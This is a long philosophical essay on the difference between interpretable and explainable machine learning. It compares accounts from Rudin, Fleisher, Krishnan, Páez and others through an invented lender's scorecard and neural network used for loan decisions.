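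Context covers the task and the surroundings, including time pressure and the stakes. The loan officer may be able to follow a LIME report at her desk but not while a customer waits on the phone. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) argues that the definition needs two contexts, one for the event and one for the explanation. In its example, a man fails to get a coffee from a smart machine, gives up, and later learns from a phone app that the machine was still cleaning itself. At the lender, such a delay could make the explanation wrong. If the developer retrains System B in the ten days between the refusal and the applicant's call, an officer who reruns the application will describe a different network from the one that refused it.

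Bohlender and Köhl require an explainer, some means of producing the explanation. They don't count a system as explainable just because suitable information exists somewhere. Suppose the supplier of the rented network charges for every rerun and the lender refuses to pay. The applicant then cannot get the fact that would help, so by this definition System B is not explainable to them. Erasmus and colleagues would still call it explainable, because for them an explanation exists whether or not anyone can obtain it.

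The remaining two variables exclude irrelevant and invented answers. A lecture on how banks assess risk might teach the applicant a lot about lending, but it is not about $S$. A letter that attributes the refusal to the applicant's income, when the estimate resulted from missed payments, might convince them but would not give them information about the refusal. Bohlender and Köhl use "information" to mean something that cannot be false. Leue and colleagues also require it to be provably correct.

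### The explainer can be a person

Fleisher calls a model explainable only if it comes with an explanation method. The relational definition requires an explainer, which need not be a program like LIME. Bohlender and Köhl allow the system itself, another system, a human expert or a manual written by engineers. Under this definition, System A is explainable to the loan officer because a colleague with the sheet can take her through the whole calculation. Fleisher's definition, read literally, leads to the stranger conclusion that it is not explainable. The relational definition also covers the auditor's question about people under 30, since $X$ can be a pattern across many decisions.

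A drawback of defining explainability this way is that someone who hears that a system is explainable learns nothing about how it works inside. A scorecard and a neural network with a loan officer on hand to explain it can both count as explainable, so Rudin would need another word for the property she wants lenders to insist on. Requirements engineers seem content with this breadth. Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) argue that explainability as a requirement goes beyond interpretability, because people also need kinds of explanation that interpretability does not usually cover. For example, an applicant may need an explanation of where to upload a payslip, which does not involve the model.

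Leue and colleagues compare several versions of the definition, which differ in how much the explainer has to achieve. Köhl and colleagues require an explanation to make any representative member of a target group understand the aspect in question. A later version by Chazette requires it only to contribute to understanding. Telling an applicant "Your payment history counted against you" contributes something, but the applicant still can't tell whether one fewer missed payment would have been enough. The weaker wording counts almost any true and relevant remark as an explanation, while the stronger one excludes partial answers that people may find useful. "Enables" is closer to the stronger version. Chazette and colleagues point out that questionnaires and usability tests can measure whether people have understood.

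The "representative member" of a group is someone with the knowledge and abilities typical of that group. Bohlender and Köhl use the concept so that one driver who can't read maps does not disqualify an explanation that works for ordinary drivers. Certification needs a standard like this because nobody can test an explanation on every future applicant. But the standard gives the lender some freedom to choose whom to satisfy. If the lender describes its typical applicant as fluent in the local language and comfortable with percentages, it can pass the test without helping people who are neither.

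### Who the addressees are

The six roles that Tomsett and colleagues distinguish are a reasonable first list of addressees. At the invented lender, each role comes with its own questions about System B:

| Role | At the lender | What this person might want to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | the developer | why the network does badly on certain files |
| Operator | the loan officer | which entries to double-check, and what to tell a customer who asks |
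| Executor | the head of lending, who set the threshold at 0.5 | how far the estimates can support that rule |
| Decision-subject | the refused applicant | what to change, or on what grounds to object |
| Data-subject | an earlier borrower whose records trained the network | how the lender uses those records |
| Examiner | the auditor | whether past decisions followed the rules |

Earlier borrowers are easy to overlook because they never see the system's output, but they may object to its use of their records or want the lender to delete them. Tomsett and colleagues point out that the effect of deletion depends on the model. Deleting a record doesn't change a neural network until someone retrains it, but it immediately changes a model that compares each new applicant directly with the most similar past borrowers. A borrower who asks for deletion would want to know which kind of model the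 lender has.

McDermid and colleagues add courts, insurers and accident investigators to the list. They also distinguish people who use a system themselves from people such as mortgage applicants, who usually receive its prediction through an expert.

In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021), the philosopher Carlos Zednik assigns different questions to Tomsett's roles. He draws on David Marr's levels of explanation in cognitive science to distinguish *what* a system is doing, *why* it does it, *how* it does it, and *where* in the system it happens. For the refused application, the answer to "what" is that the network turned these 20 figures into 0.38. The answer to "why" identifies the facts about the applicant that the network was responding to, the answer to "how" gives the steps of the computation, and the answer to "where" identifies the units that carry them out. Developers need answers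 to "how" and "where" to repair the system, while applicants and auditors mostly ask "what" and "why".

Some evidence suggests that different groups look for different things in explanations. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, used a language model to sort about 2,000 papers on interpreting models that process text. Researchers outside that field rarely used explanations of a model's internal components, which fits Zednik's division. But they also preferred popular methods such as LIME, which Calderon and Reichart think is probably because the software is easy to use. So the pattern may partly reflect which tools are easy to use rather than what people want to know.

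### Two applicants with the same role

Roles are too coarse for deciding what explanation someone needs. *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, by Harini Suresh and colleagues, gives the example of a diagnostic model whose "consumers" include both doctors and patients. They have the same role but very different medical knowledge, so they probably need different explanations. Sorting people by expertise instead, from novice to expert, ignores what they know from experience.

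Suresh and colleagues describe a person's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (theories like those in textbooks), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the domain that the data come from, or the milieu (the physical and social surroundings). Needs have three levels: long-term goals, shorter-term objectives that serve those goals, and immediate tasks.

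Suppose System B refuses two people. One teaches statistics and could make sense of LIME's weights. The other grew up in a district where banks used to routinely refuse residents loans, a practice known as redlining. She has no formal knowledge of machine learning, so a scale from novice to expert would put her at the bottom, but she may notice at once that "years at current address" is a stand-in for living in that district. Both applicants have the long-term goal of buying a house. The teacher's objective is to qualify next year, and her task is to compare a few altered applications. The other applicant's objective is to challenge the refusal, and her task is to find out whether similar people from other districts got loans. She therefore needs much the same information as an auditor, although she has a different role and shares little of an auditor's knowledge.

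Suresh and colleagues tested their framework on 58 papers on interpretability and found that it could consistently describe the stakeholders in them. The same team designed the categories and did the coding. The test shows that the vocabulary is broad enough, but not that it helps people design better explanations.

### What the explanation is for

Leue and colleagues add a purpose to the six variables, meaning a goal that the explanation should help to reach, such as trust or satisfaction. This seems right for the same reason that a definition of "interpretable" should mention a purpose. Someone could include the purpose in the aspect ("what I could change" or "what I could object to"), but it is harder to forget as a separate variable.

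Practitioners reached a similar conclusion at a workshop described in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020). The 33 participants worked in machine learning, design, law and policy. One of their definitions makes explainability relative to a stakeholder, a context and a chosen goal, and requires the explanation to bring the stakeholder's mental picture of the model closer to how the model behaves. Under another, a model is explainable if it and its users make better decisions together than either could alone. All the definitions include the context, the stakeholders, the goal and the need for a digestible summary.

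Bhatt and colleagues conclude that explainability loosely refers to tools that let a stakeholder understand the reasoning behind an output and, when necessary, contest it. The relational definition does not include contesting, so if the lender explains a refusal perfectly but accepts no appeals, it satisfies that definition and arguably fails this one. However, nobody attended the workshop as a refused applicant or patient, so it is better evidence of what professionals think such people need than of what those people would ask for.

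W. James Murdoch and colleagues, in *Definitions, Methods, and Applications in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019), make the audience and its purpose part of interpretability. They define interpretable machine learning as the extraction of relevant knowledge from a model about relationships that are in the data or that the model has learned. Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. Knowing that System B relies on the application's reference number is relevant to a developer looking for faults, but useless to an executive forecasting next year's losses.

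"Extraction" is the weak point in this definition, since someone can extract knowledge without communicating it to anyone. For Calderon and Reichart, an interpretability method extracts insights from a system, while an explanation also communicates them to stakeholders in terms they understand. Running LIME on the refused application is therefore interpretation, and the officer explains the refusal only when she tells the applicant what the result means.

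Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, give the fullest account of what explanations are for. They collected more than 100 publications that recommend explanations as a way to satisfy stakeholders' desiderata, their word for what people want from a system, such as fairness, safety, usability or someone to hold responsible. In their model, a method provides information, the information helps a stakeholder understand the system, that understanding affects whether the stakeholder's desiderata are satisfied, and unsatisfied desiderata lead to further explanation. Context affects how well the information produces understanding and how much that understanding helps satisfy the desiderata.

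They also distinguish two ways of satisfying a desideratum. Fairness is *substantially* satisfied if the system is fair, and *epistemically* satisfied if the stakeholder can tell whether and how far it is fair. An explanation can always contribute to epistemic satisfaction. If the auditor learns that System B marks down people under 30 for no good reason, she knows that the network is unfair, but it stays unfair until someone changes it. For a few desiderata, an explanation contributes to both kinds of satisfaction. A loan officer who understands an estimate well enough to overrule it has more control over the decision and also knows how much control she has.

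Langer and colleagues claim that, in general, explanations satisfy desiderata by helping people understand the system. This is doubtful for some of the desiderata they list. For example, a company that introduces a system wants people to accept it, and a reassuring letter may achieve that without helping them understand it. Chazette and colleagues list persuasiveness among the qualities that explanations can improve, and report that explanations can lead users to agree with a system when it is wrong. Langer and colleagues' claim works better as advice to seek acceptance through understanding, since acceptance is only worth having if people would still accept the system once they understood it. There is also little evidence for the rest of the chain from explanations to satisfied desiderata, as Langer and colleagues note that most of the publications they collected assert that explanations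 satisfy a desideratum without testing it.

The agreement between these accounts is weaker evidence for the relational view because their authors overlap. Timo Speith co-authored all three papers (Köhl et al., Chazette et al. and Langer et al.), and Köhl's paper shares three further authors with Langer's. The workshop definitions are a more independent source of support.

### When one person's understanding harms another

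If explainability depends on the addressee, making a system explainable to one person can conflict with what another wants. Tomsett and colleagues mention the lender's fear that applicants will game the score, and Langer and colleagues describe the same problem with tests for job candidates. A candidate with a low score may ask why, but a good answer could make the test useless if it shows everyone how to pass. Langer and colleagues conclude that some desiderata are unjustified, depending on the context and on moral and legal considerations.

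The loan example suggests that the conflict is narrower than lenders may fear. Applicants who learn how much a missed payment counts against them in System A can't do much except pay on time, because the record comes from other lenders. Paying on time may well improve their finances and make them a better risk. But applicants can overstate their income if the lender doesn't check it. The lender could therefore explain the effect of missed payments and keep the income formula secret. System A would then be explainable to applicants with respect to missed payments but not income, which is more accurate than just calling it "explainable". The lender could also ask for payslips, which would give it much less reason to hide anything.

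Other conflicts involve third parties. If the lender shows the applicant three similar past borrowers, the lender may reveal something about those borrowers' debts. Participants at the workshop thought that privacy rules make explanations based on training data unlikely in medicine, though many other fields have less strict rules. Companies that sell models worry about revealing trade secrets. Chazette and colleagues list 57 qualities that explainability may affect, so that engineers can look for such trade-offs before they build a system. They mark the effect on privacy as both positive and negative, because an explanation can also reveal that a system uses sensitive data it does not need.

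Explanations can also favour some applicants over others. Workshop participants discussed a tool that screens applications to rent apartments. Brokers and experienced applicants would probably use its explanations to improve their next application, while people already at a disadvantage would keep being rejected. The gap between the two groups could grow even if the tool were explainable to both, in the sense that both understood its reasons. One participant suggested simpler models with explanations people can act on.

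### One record for several questions

Audiences that need different information can each be given a separate explanation, but the relational definition does not ensure that these explanations fit together. The lender could tell the applicant that missed payments lowered the estimate, and tell the auditor that the number of years at the current address did. Both statements might be true, but neither reader would learn what the other had been told.

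*Explanation for Whom?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a different approach, starting from a developer and a regulator who carefully read the same plot of feature weights and disagree about whether it explains anything. The usual tests of such a plot check whether it is faithful to the model, uses few features and stays stable from run to run. These tests concern the plot's relation to the model and reveal little about whether it answers the reader's question. The paper finds the same gap in the deductive-nomological account of explanation. A correct deduction of System B's output from its weights answers "Why did the network return 0.38?", but it doesn't help an applicant who asks "Why did I get less than my neighbour?"

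The proposed remedy is a "hospitable" record. It gives a marked answer to each of several legitimate questions about a case, draws all the answers from the same decision, and leaves the places where they diverge visible. For the refused application, part of such a record might read:

- **Why did the lender refuse?** The network returned 0.38, and the lender approves at 0.5 or more.
- **Would one missed payment instead of two have been enough?** Yes. With that change, the network returns 0.55.
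- **Which features mattered most for applications like this one?** More than one missed payment, at −0.21 according to LIME.

Adding 0.21 to 0.38 gives 0.59, but the rerun gave 0.55. A record meant for both developers and applicants would keep both figures, even though leaving one out would make a letter tidier. It would label which figure came from the network and which from the surrogate, so a developer can see how far LIME was off and an applicant can see which figure to rely on.

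The idea works best for questions about a single case. The auditor's question about people under 30 can't be answered without many records. Someone also has to decide which questions are legitimate, and the lender and the applicant may disagree about that as much as they do about how much explanation is enough. If everyone sees the whole record, a dishonest applicant may learn from it what to falsify. If the lender hides some entries from applicants, it is again giving different explanations to different audiences. A shared record would still help, because an auditor with full access could check what the lender had left out of the applicant's copy.

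## The case for one concept, or for neither

A lender could keep such a shared record without deciding whether it makes System B "interpretable" or "explainable". Some writers think the two words aren't worth distinguishing. The computer scientist Tim Miller treats them as equivalent, and Beisbart and Räz want to define both in terms of understanding. Krishnan says neither should be a goal in itself. Páez keeps understanding as the goal but wants to stop using the word "explanation" for whatever provides it.

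### One concept with two names

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on how people explain things to each other, Miller (2017) equates interpretability with explainability. He defines both as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. He distinguishes them from explanation and justification. An explanation is one way to get this understanding, and designing a system whose decisions are easier to understand is another. A justification tells people why a decision is good, but doesn't necessarily describe how the system reached it.

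Miller can therefore still express Rudin's contrast by saying that System A's decisions are easy to understand as they stand, while System B's need explanations. His usage, unlike Fleisher's definitions, also makes System A explainable to the loan officer, because she can understand its decisions.

Beisbart and Räz suggest that interpretability is about objectual understanding, or understanding a thing as a whole, because people also ask questions about models that don't begin with "why". The auditor wants to know what System B does with applicants under 30, and the developer wants to know which units cause a fault. Someone who understood the whole network could answer both questions and also say why it returned 0.38. Beisbart and Räz add that even why-questions may need different kinds of explanation for different models, so their approach may not produce a unified picture.

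A single concept based on objectual understanding fits some cases badly. If "explainable" means the same as "interpretable", and both require understanding the whole model, Lipton's large decision tree is barely explainable, even though an applicant can follow the explanation of their own refusal.

One remedy is to merge the words and then label the different kinds of interpretability. Räz, who discusses explainable AI under the heading of interpretability, proposes a notation for this. Let $M$ be the model, $F$ the function from inputs to outputs that it computes, $O$ the training procedure and $\hat{y}$ a single output. An arrow runs from what does the explaining to what needs explaining:

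- $M \rightarrow \hat{y}$ uses the model to explain one output, as when the loan officer works through the scorecard.
- $\{D', F\} \rightarrow \hat{y}$ uses new data $D'$ and the model's responses to them. LIME fits this description, since it needs only invented applicants and the network's outputs.
- $\{M, O\} \rightarrow F$ uses the model and its training to explain its general behaviour, such as why it works well on applicants it has never seen.

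These labels are more informative than "interpretable" and "explainable", but they don't capture Rudin's distinction. Räz also gives the label $M \rightarrow \hat{y}$ to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. A saliency map and a worked scorecard therefore get the same label, although a reader can check every step only in the scorecard.

### What the other definitions lose

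Making the two words synonyms would take a different distinction away from each of the other views:

| View | What it could no longer express with the two words |
|---|---|
| Rudin | A lender should use an interpretable model instead of explaining a black box |
| Fleisher | An applicant can understand a refusal without understanding the model |
| Erasmus and colleagues | An output has an explanation, even if nobody understands it |
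| Requirements engineers | A system can be explainable because a person is there to explain it, whatever its inner workings |

Although people could still express these ideas in longer phrases, losing the separate terms matters, most of all for Rudin, because her distinction supports a rule about which models lenders may use. If a regulator required "interpretable" models and the word also meant "explainable", a lender could keep System B, attach LIME and claim to comply.

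Even someone who treats "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms needs more than one measure of an explanation's quality. *Explaining Explanations* recommends judging explanations by how complete they are as well as how understandable, and letting people choose a more detailed description that is harder to understand. It also repeats a warning that people are biased towards simple descriptions, so researchers who rely only on human ratings may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. Beisbart and Räz give another reason to distinguish explanation from understanding. They suggest that explanations of networks have to be true, while understanding may not have to be.

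### Krishnan's argument against interpretability as a goal

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether people need either concept. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, and Andrea Pedeferri, in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report* (2022), describe an argument with four premises:

1. "Interpretable", "explainable" and similar words have no clear meaning for algorithms. Defining them as "understandable" doesn't help, because it leaves open what understanding is, and whether people should understand the output, the inner workings or the justification.
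2. People want interpretability for the sake of other things, mainly justified belief in a model's outputs, protection against discrimination, and a way of combining a model's judgement with a person's.
3. They can state each of these purposes without using the words.
4. They can often achieve the purposes by other means.

Krishnan concludes that researchers should pursue the purposes directly and treat interpretability as one possible tool.

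The first premise is only partly true. The definition by Barceló and colleagues is exact, and Fleisher specifies what understanding a decision requires. But these definitions are precise about different things, so a lender that promises an "interpretable" model still hasn't promised anything definite. Lipton made the same complaint and responded by trying to refine the discussion. A vague concept can still be useful, as "healthy" is to doctors. The case for dropping interpretability as a goal therefore rests mainly on the other premises.

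#### Justified belief

Krishnan appeals to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can give reasons. On this view, the lender is justified in believing an estimate of 0.38 if about 38% of the people who get such an estimate repay their loans. Checking this requires records of repayment but no understanding of the network. But the lender refuses these people, so it never learns whether they would have repaid. To check the estimate, it could lend to a random 200 of them and see whether about 76 repay.

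Buijsman objects that a model can be reliable in general and still wrong about an unusual case. He expects Krishnan to answer that software can detect unusual cases without explaining anything. But detecting an unusual case doesn't show whether the model handled it sensibly. Suppose an applicant has just returned from ten years abroad and has an almost empty credit file. A program could flag the file as unusual, but the loan officer still wouldn't know whether System B treated the missing history as a bad one. Buijsman allows that it is partly an empirical question whether people catch more mistakes when they know why a model gave an output.

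#### Discrimination

Krishnan's argument is strongest in cases of discrimination. Suppose an auditor finds that System B refused 400 of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group and 250 of 1,000 from another. The gap might be due to differences in income or payment history, so she compares only people with one missed payment and incomes between 40,000 and 50,000. Among these, the network refused 30 of 100 in the first group and 15 of 100 in the second. She then finds that the training data contains very few borrowers from the first group. She now has good evidence of discrimination and a possible cause, even though nobody understands the network.

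She might have learned less from reading the model, because Leblanc points out that even a readable formula doesn't show whether a model is fair. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) similarly reports growing recognition that transparency, explainability and interpretability are often means to other goals, such as fairness or challenging a decision, and that they serve those goals inadequately.

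The audit does depend on somebody choosing what to measure. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) argues that people need interpretability when they can't fully formalise what they want from a system, giving a "fair" classifier for loan approval as one example. It says that sorting letters by postal code doesn't need explanations, because the problem is well studied or mistakes have no serious consequences. Suppose System B refuses both ethnic groups equally often but marks people down for once asking a bank for more time to pay. Many people would call this unfair, but the audit would miss it because nobody thought to check. A developer who found out what the network responds to might notice it.

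This weakens the third premise without refuting it. People can say they want fair lending without mentioning interpretability, but they may not be able to say in advance everything that fairness rules out.

#### Combining human and machine judgement

Suppose half of all applicants would repay, and the loan officer is three times as likely to recommend approval for an applicant who would repay as for one who wouldn't. Her recommendation then raises the probability of repayment from 50% to 75%. If System B is equally good and its mistakes are independent of hers, a recommendation from both raises the probability to 90%, because the odds of repayment become 3 × 3 to 1. If System B merely repeats her way of judging missed payments, its agreement leaves the probability at 75%.

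The lender therefore needs to know whether the officer and the network rely on the same information. Krishnan argues that the lender can find out by examining the training data and testing which features the network tracks, without following the steps of the calculation. Buijsman replies that this may not settle a disagreement. If the officer and the network both consider the two missed payments and the three years in the job, and only the officer would approve, knowing that they used the same facts doesn't show whose conclusion is better, and people who disagree like this ask each other for reasons.

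### How wide is "interpretability"?

Whether the fourth premise is true depends on how broadly interpretability is defined. Testing which features a network tracks is close to what LIME does. Fleisher would count the results as an explanation if they gave someone information about causal patterns. Under Casper's definition, even a comparison of refusal rates is an interpretability method, since it helps people describe something new about the system. Krishnan's "other means" are clearly alternatives to interpretability only if the term means understanding a model's inner workings.

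So Krishnan's argument works well against anyone who insists on understanding a model's inner workings before checking it for discrimination. It is much weaker against people who use "interpretability" as broadly as Casper does, because they already judge methods by their practical results. Krishnan doesn't claim that her case for abandoning the concepts is decisive, and she accepts that interpretability may be useful against discrimination as "one tool among many".

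Grote reaches a similar position for medicine without giving up the word. He holds that a model's opacity is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that the model works on new patients or to help clinicians make good decisions with it. A hospital can then ask which of an interpretable model, an explanation method or evidence of reliability would best serve those purposes.

### Is understanding worth having anyway?

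Beisbart and Räz think that Krishnan draws her conclusion too quickly, and they offer two replies. One is that interpretability may be valuable in itself, because understanding is often considered one of the ultimate goals of science. They acknowledge that this reply is weakened by the fact that scientists want to understand only phenomena worth studying. A model of how proteins fold might be worth understanding for its own sake, but it is hard to see why one lender's network would be.

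Their better reply compares interpretability to money, which is useful even to people who don't yet know what they will buy. A lender that understands its model can deal with problems it didn't foresee. If unemployment suddenly rises, for example, past refusal rates and repayment records may be a poor guide, but someone who knows how the model uses income and job history can work out which estimates to distrust.

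The comparison with money is limited because money can buy almost anything, while understanding usually serves particular purposes. An applicant benefits from knowing that one fewer missed payment would have changed the result, but an auditor learns almost nothing about other people from that fact. The reply is therefore a much stronger argument for a broad understanding of the whole model than for LIME reports. Nobody has that broad understanding of System B, so the lender would have to pay for research that may fail or use a simpler model.

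A related worry is that people will neglect understanding if they judge it only by its immediate uses. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods have extra overhead and must compete with black-box methods that don't. The methods that win may not be the ones that produced any understanding. This is a good reason to fund some research before it has a practical use, but not a reason for a lender to prefer an expensive explanation to a cheap audit that finds the same fault.

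### Páez's case against "explanation"

Páez agrees with Krishnan that the vocabulary is confused but thinks that understanding is the right goal. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez criticises the attempt by Erasmus and colleagues to apply four theories of scientific explanation to neural networks. Besides raising objections about laws and causes, he argues that they take Carl Hempel's inductive-statistical account, which was meant to explain individual events, and use it to explain why a network is usually accurate.

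Páez also doesn't think that statistics can explain an individual output. A trained network doesn't behave randomly, so its weights and constants provide no statistical law. The remaining option is a correlation between inputs and outputs, but this only restates that the model is reliable. If 90% of System B's refusals are correct, an applicant who hears this learns that their refusal was probably correct, but not what led to it.

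Páez sees three ways forward once the traditional theories fail. People could stipulate a new meaning for "explanation", stop requiring explanations to be true, or give up the idea that AI needs a single concept of explanation and concentrate on understanding. He chooses the last because it allows anything that helps people understand a system, whether or not anyone calls it an explanation.

He measures understanding by successful use of a system, which includes being able to tell what would happen if things were different. If a lender tests this with ten altered applications, someone who guesses which ones System B would approve has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more right. The altered applications should differ from any the applicant has already seen, or the test may only measure memory.

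By this standard, Páez finds that telling people what would have changed a result often isn't enough. Such statements usually describe the "closest" change, and he sees no principled way to measure closeness. On the scorecard, the refused applicant could succeed with one missed payment fewer or with 15,000 more in income. Suppose one missed payment counts as one unit of distance. If 10,000 of income also counts as one unit, the change in missed payments is closer (1 against 1.5). If 20,000 of income counts as one unit, the change in income is closer (0.75 against 1). Many methods also treat the inputs as causally independent, although changing jobs for a higher income would reset the applicant's years in the job.

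Páez therefore prefers simple surrogates of the whole model, such as small decision trees, because people can follow other branches and see how the features work together. He most needs the distinction between interpretable models and explanations of black boxes here. His main example of a surrogate is a short list of if-then rules for predicting strokes, which Rudin helped to develop. But those rules came from patient data and make their own predictions, so the list isn't a surrogate for another model. The list can be wrong only about strokes, while a surrogate can also be wrong about the network it imitates, so someone who learned to use the surrogate successfully might still misunderstand the system that makes the decisions. To detect this, the lender has to compare the applicant's answers with System B's outputs, not the surrogate's.

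### What a refused applicant needs

Statistics may be enough for an applicant who suspects discrimination. If the lender refuses people from one group twice as often as similar people from another, the refusal rates are better evidence than any account of a single case. But an applicant who suspects a mistake in their own file needs to know what to dispute. If a clerk recorded one missed payment as two, the lender could truthfully say that its estimates are reliable and its refusal rates equal across groups without helping the applicant find the error.

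Miller's survey helps explain why such an answer is unsatisfying. He reports that people ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, and that a statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy them unless it comes with a cause that explains it. The applicant may want to know why the lender refused instead of approving, why a neighbour got a loan, or why the same lender approved a similar application three years ago. Answering each question requires a different fact, and none of them can be answered with an overall accuracy figure.

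Identifying the cause of a decision doesn't necessarily justify it. Krishnan compares causal accounts of a network to answering someone's question by describing how one's own neurons fired. The comparison fits a list of System B's weights, but not the statement that the result depended on a second missed payment, because the applicant can check and dispute that statement. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) illustrates the harder problem with Lucie, an applicant whom a program called SmartCredit rates as high risk. The book concedes that its account, even if it is on the right track, hasn't given her a way to get a justification for that rating from the program.

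Krishnan could still say that people don't need the word "explainable" to state what lenders owe the refused applicant. A rule might require lenders to tell every refused applicant which recorded facts, if corrected, would have changed the result. This is clearer than a demand for "explainable AI", so her third premise holds here, but her fourth fails because a lender that follows the rule is giving the applicant an explanation, even if the rule doesn't use that word.

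## Whether an explanation must be understood, and whether it must be accurate

Most people would agree that a lender explains a refusal when it tells the applicant which recorded facts led to it. They disagree about whether an accurate account that nobody can follow, such as the full list of System B's weights, is also an explanation. They also disagree about whether an account counts if the applicant can follow it but it is partly false, as with a LIME report.

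### Can something explain if nobody understands it?

On a pragmatic account, people explain things to an audience, so whether a statement explains depends partly on who asked and what they wanted to know. Erasmus and colleagues cite the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein, who consider the traditional theories of explanation incomplete because those theories ignore such factors. They also cite Potochnik, who holds that an explanation should suit its audience. On this view, the list of weights explains nothing to an applicant who asked why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it.

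Erasmus and colleagues reject this. They hold that a statement is an explanation if it represents the world accurately and is connected to what is being explained in one of the traditional ways, whether or not anyone finds it satisfying. Their argument relies on the view that understanding requires both an explanation and something that depends on the person, which philosophers describe differently. For Henk de Regt it is a theory that the scientist finds intelligible, for Michael Strevens a psychological state of grasping, and for Kareem Khalifa a cognitive state that resembles scientific knowledge.

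Let $U_s$ mean that person $s$ understands the output, $E$ that an explanation of it exists, and $G_s$ that $s$ has the extra ingredient. Then

$$U_s \Rightarrow (E \text{ and } G_s)$$

Understanding an output requires an explanation, but an explanation may exist even when nobody understands the output, because $G_s$ may be missing. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that people can explain things they don't understand, and they think learners do this all the time. For example, a student might write out a correct proof in an exam weeks before she sees why it works.

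The logic is sound, but it doesn't refute the pragmatic account, because the formula is compatible with a further rule that an explanation must be understandable to some audience. Someone who accepts that rule will say $E$ is false for the list of weights. The student's proof doesn't settle the matter, because her teacher understands it. Pragmatists can also admit that a good explanation sometimes fails, for instance because the applicant wasn't listening. The hard case is an explanation nobody could follow, such as System B's 12,100 multiplications.

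Understanding may not require an explanation, since Páez thinks people can also understand a system through examples and tinkering. Erasmus and colleagues could give up the claim that it does and keep their conclusion, which requires only that an explanation can exist without understanding.

They also don't count an output's physical causes as its explanation, because people who call for explainable AI aren't asking for those. But this reason supports the pragmatists' view. If the people who want explanations determine which sense of the word is relevant, it matters that they also want explanations they can understand.

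Erasmus and colleagues have a better, practical reason for their usage. People can choose the type of explanation that suits their purpose without making the audience part of the definition.

### Is System B explainable before anyone attaches LIME?

Suppose the lender has just trained System B and used it to refuse the applicant, but has no explanation software yet. Whether System B is already explainable depends on the account:

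| Account | Is System B explainable yet? | What would LIME add? |
|---|---|---|
| Erasmus and colleagues | Yes, because the weights, constants and credit file entail 0.38 | A second explanation that is easier to understand |
| Pragmatic account | It depends on the question and on whether someone can answer it for the person asking | Perhaps an answer that the lender couldn't give before |
| Fleisher, read literally | No, because no explanation method accompanies it | An explanation method, which makes System B explainable to the people it helps |

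To a pragmatist, a model can be explainable without LIME. "Explainable" means that someone can explain it, and the loan officer may only need to rerun the application with one missed payment and report the result, 0.55.

Even the list of weights can answer somebody's question. Suppose System B returns 0.38 on one computer and 0.44 on another, and an engineer wants to know why. She can have a program compare the two calculations line by line until it finds the first number that doesn't match, perhaps a weight that somebody copied wrongly. The record that is useless to the applicant explains the difference to the engineer. So on a pragmatic account, whether the list of weights is an explanation depends on the question it is supposed to answer.

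For a promise to applicants, the pragmatic sense is more useful, because it commits the lender to answering particular questions for particular people.

But an explanation must do more than please its audience. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which uses the example of software that spots fake reviews, describes a dilemma: explanations that reproduce what happens inside a model can strike users as opaque or arbitrary, while those modelled on how people explain things to each other seem useful and persuasive but may have little to do with what the model did. The study contrasts the view that a good explanation reflects the model's internal causes with the view that people should judge explanations by what they mean to someone in a particular situation.

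Usefulness can't replace accuracy, because an explanation often has to be accurate to be useful. An applicant who spends a year raising their income because a letter advised it won't improve their chances if the network's decision depended on something else.

### The rationalization objection

A person rationalizes when they invent respectable reasons for something they did on other grounds. Some critics suspect that post hoc explanations do the same for black boxes. Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong. Babic and colleagues, who write about medical AI, warn that they may have no causal connection to the prediction and may leave people with only an "ersatz understanding" of the system. Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection and states it as an argument:

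1. A surrogate computes a different function from the black box.
2. It represents the black box with imperfect accuracy.
3. If a surrogate has both of these features, it probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore, surrogates don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

The conclusion is milder than the critics' claims, since it allows that surrogates provide a little real understanding. Fleisher chose this version because it is easier to defend, so refuting it also refutes the stronger versions. He accepts the first two premises and rejects the third.

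Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) build a similar objection into their definitions in the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They call an explanation faithful to the degree that it accurately represents what the model computes, which requires more than matching the model's outputs. If a surrogate were completely faithful, they argue, the original model would count as interpretable, not as a black box. So a surrogate for a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

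Under these definitions, post hoc explanation can never succeed completely, because the model would then count as interpretable. But this is partly a matter of labels. If the developer found a short and exact description of System B, people would have explained the network, even if they then stopped calling it a black box. It seems a more serious worry that nobody may know how faithful a surrogate is, and the remedy is to test the surrogate.

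### What surrogates have in common with the ideal gas law

Fleisher rejects the third premise because scientists gain understanding from models with both of these features. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of $n$ moles of gas, where $R$ is a constant. It treats the molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions:

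$$P = \frac{nRT}{V - nb} - \frac{an^2}{V^2}$$

Here $b$ allows for the molecules' size and $a$ for their attraction. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 24.6 litres, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 1.001 atmospheres and the corrected equation gives about 0.997. In half a litre, they give 49 and 39 atmospheres. The ideal gas law is almost exact for the thin gas, but the pressure it gives for the compressed gas is about 25% too high. A student who learns the ideal gas law still understands gases better than before.

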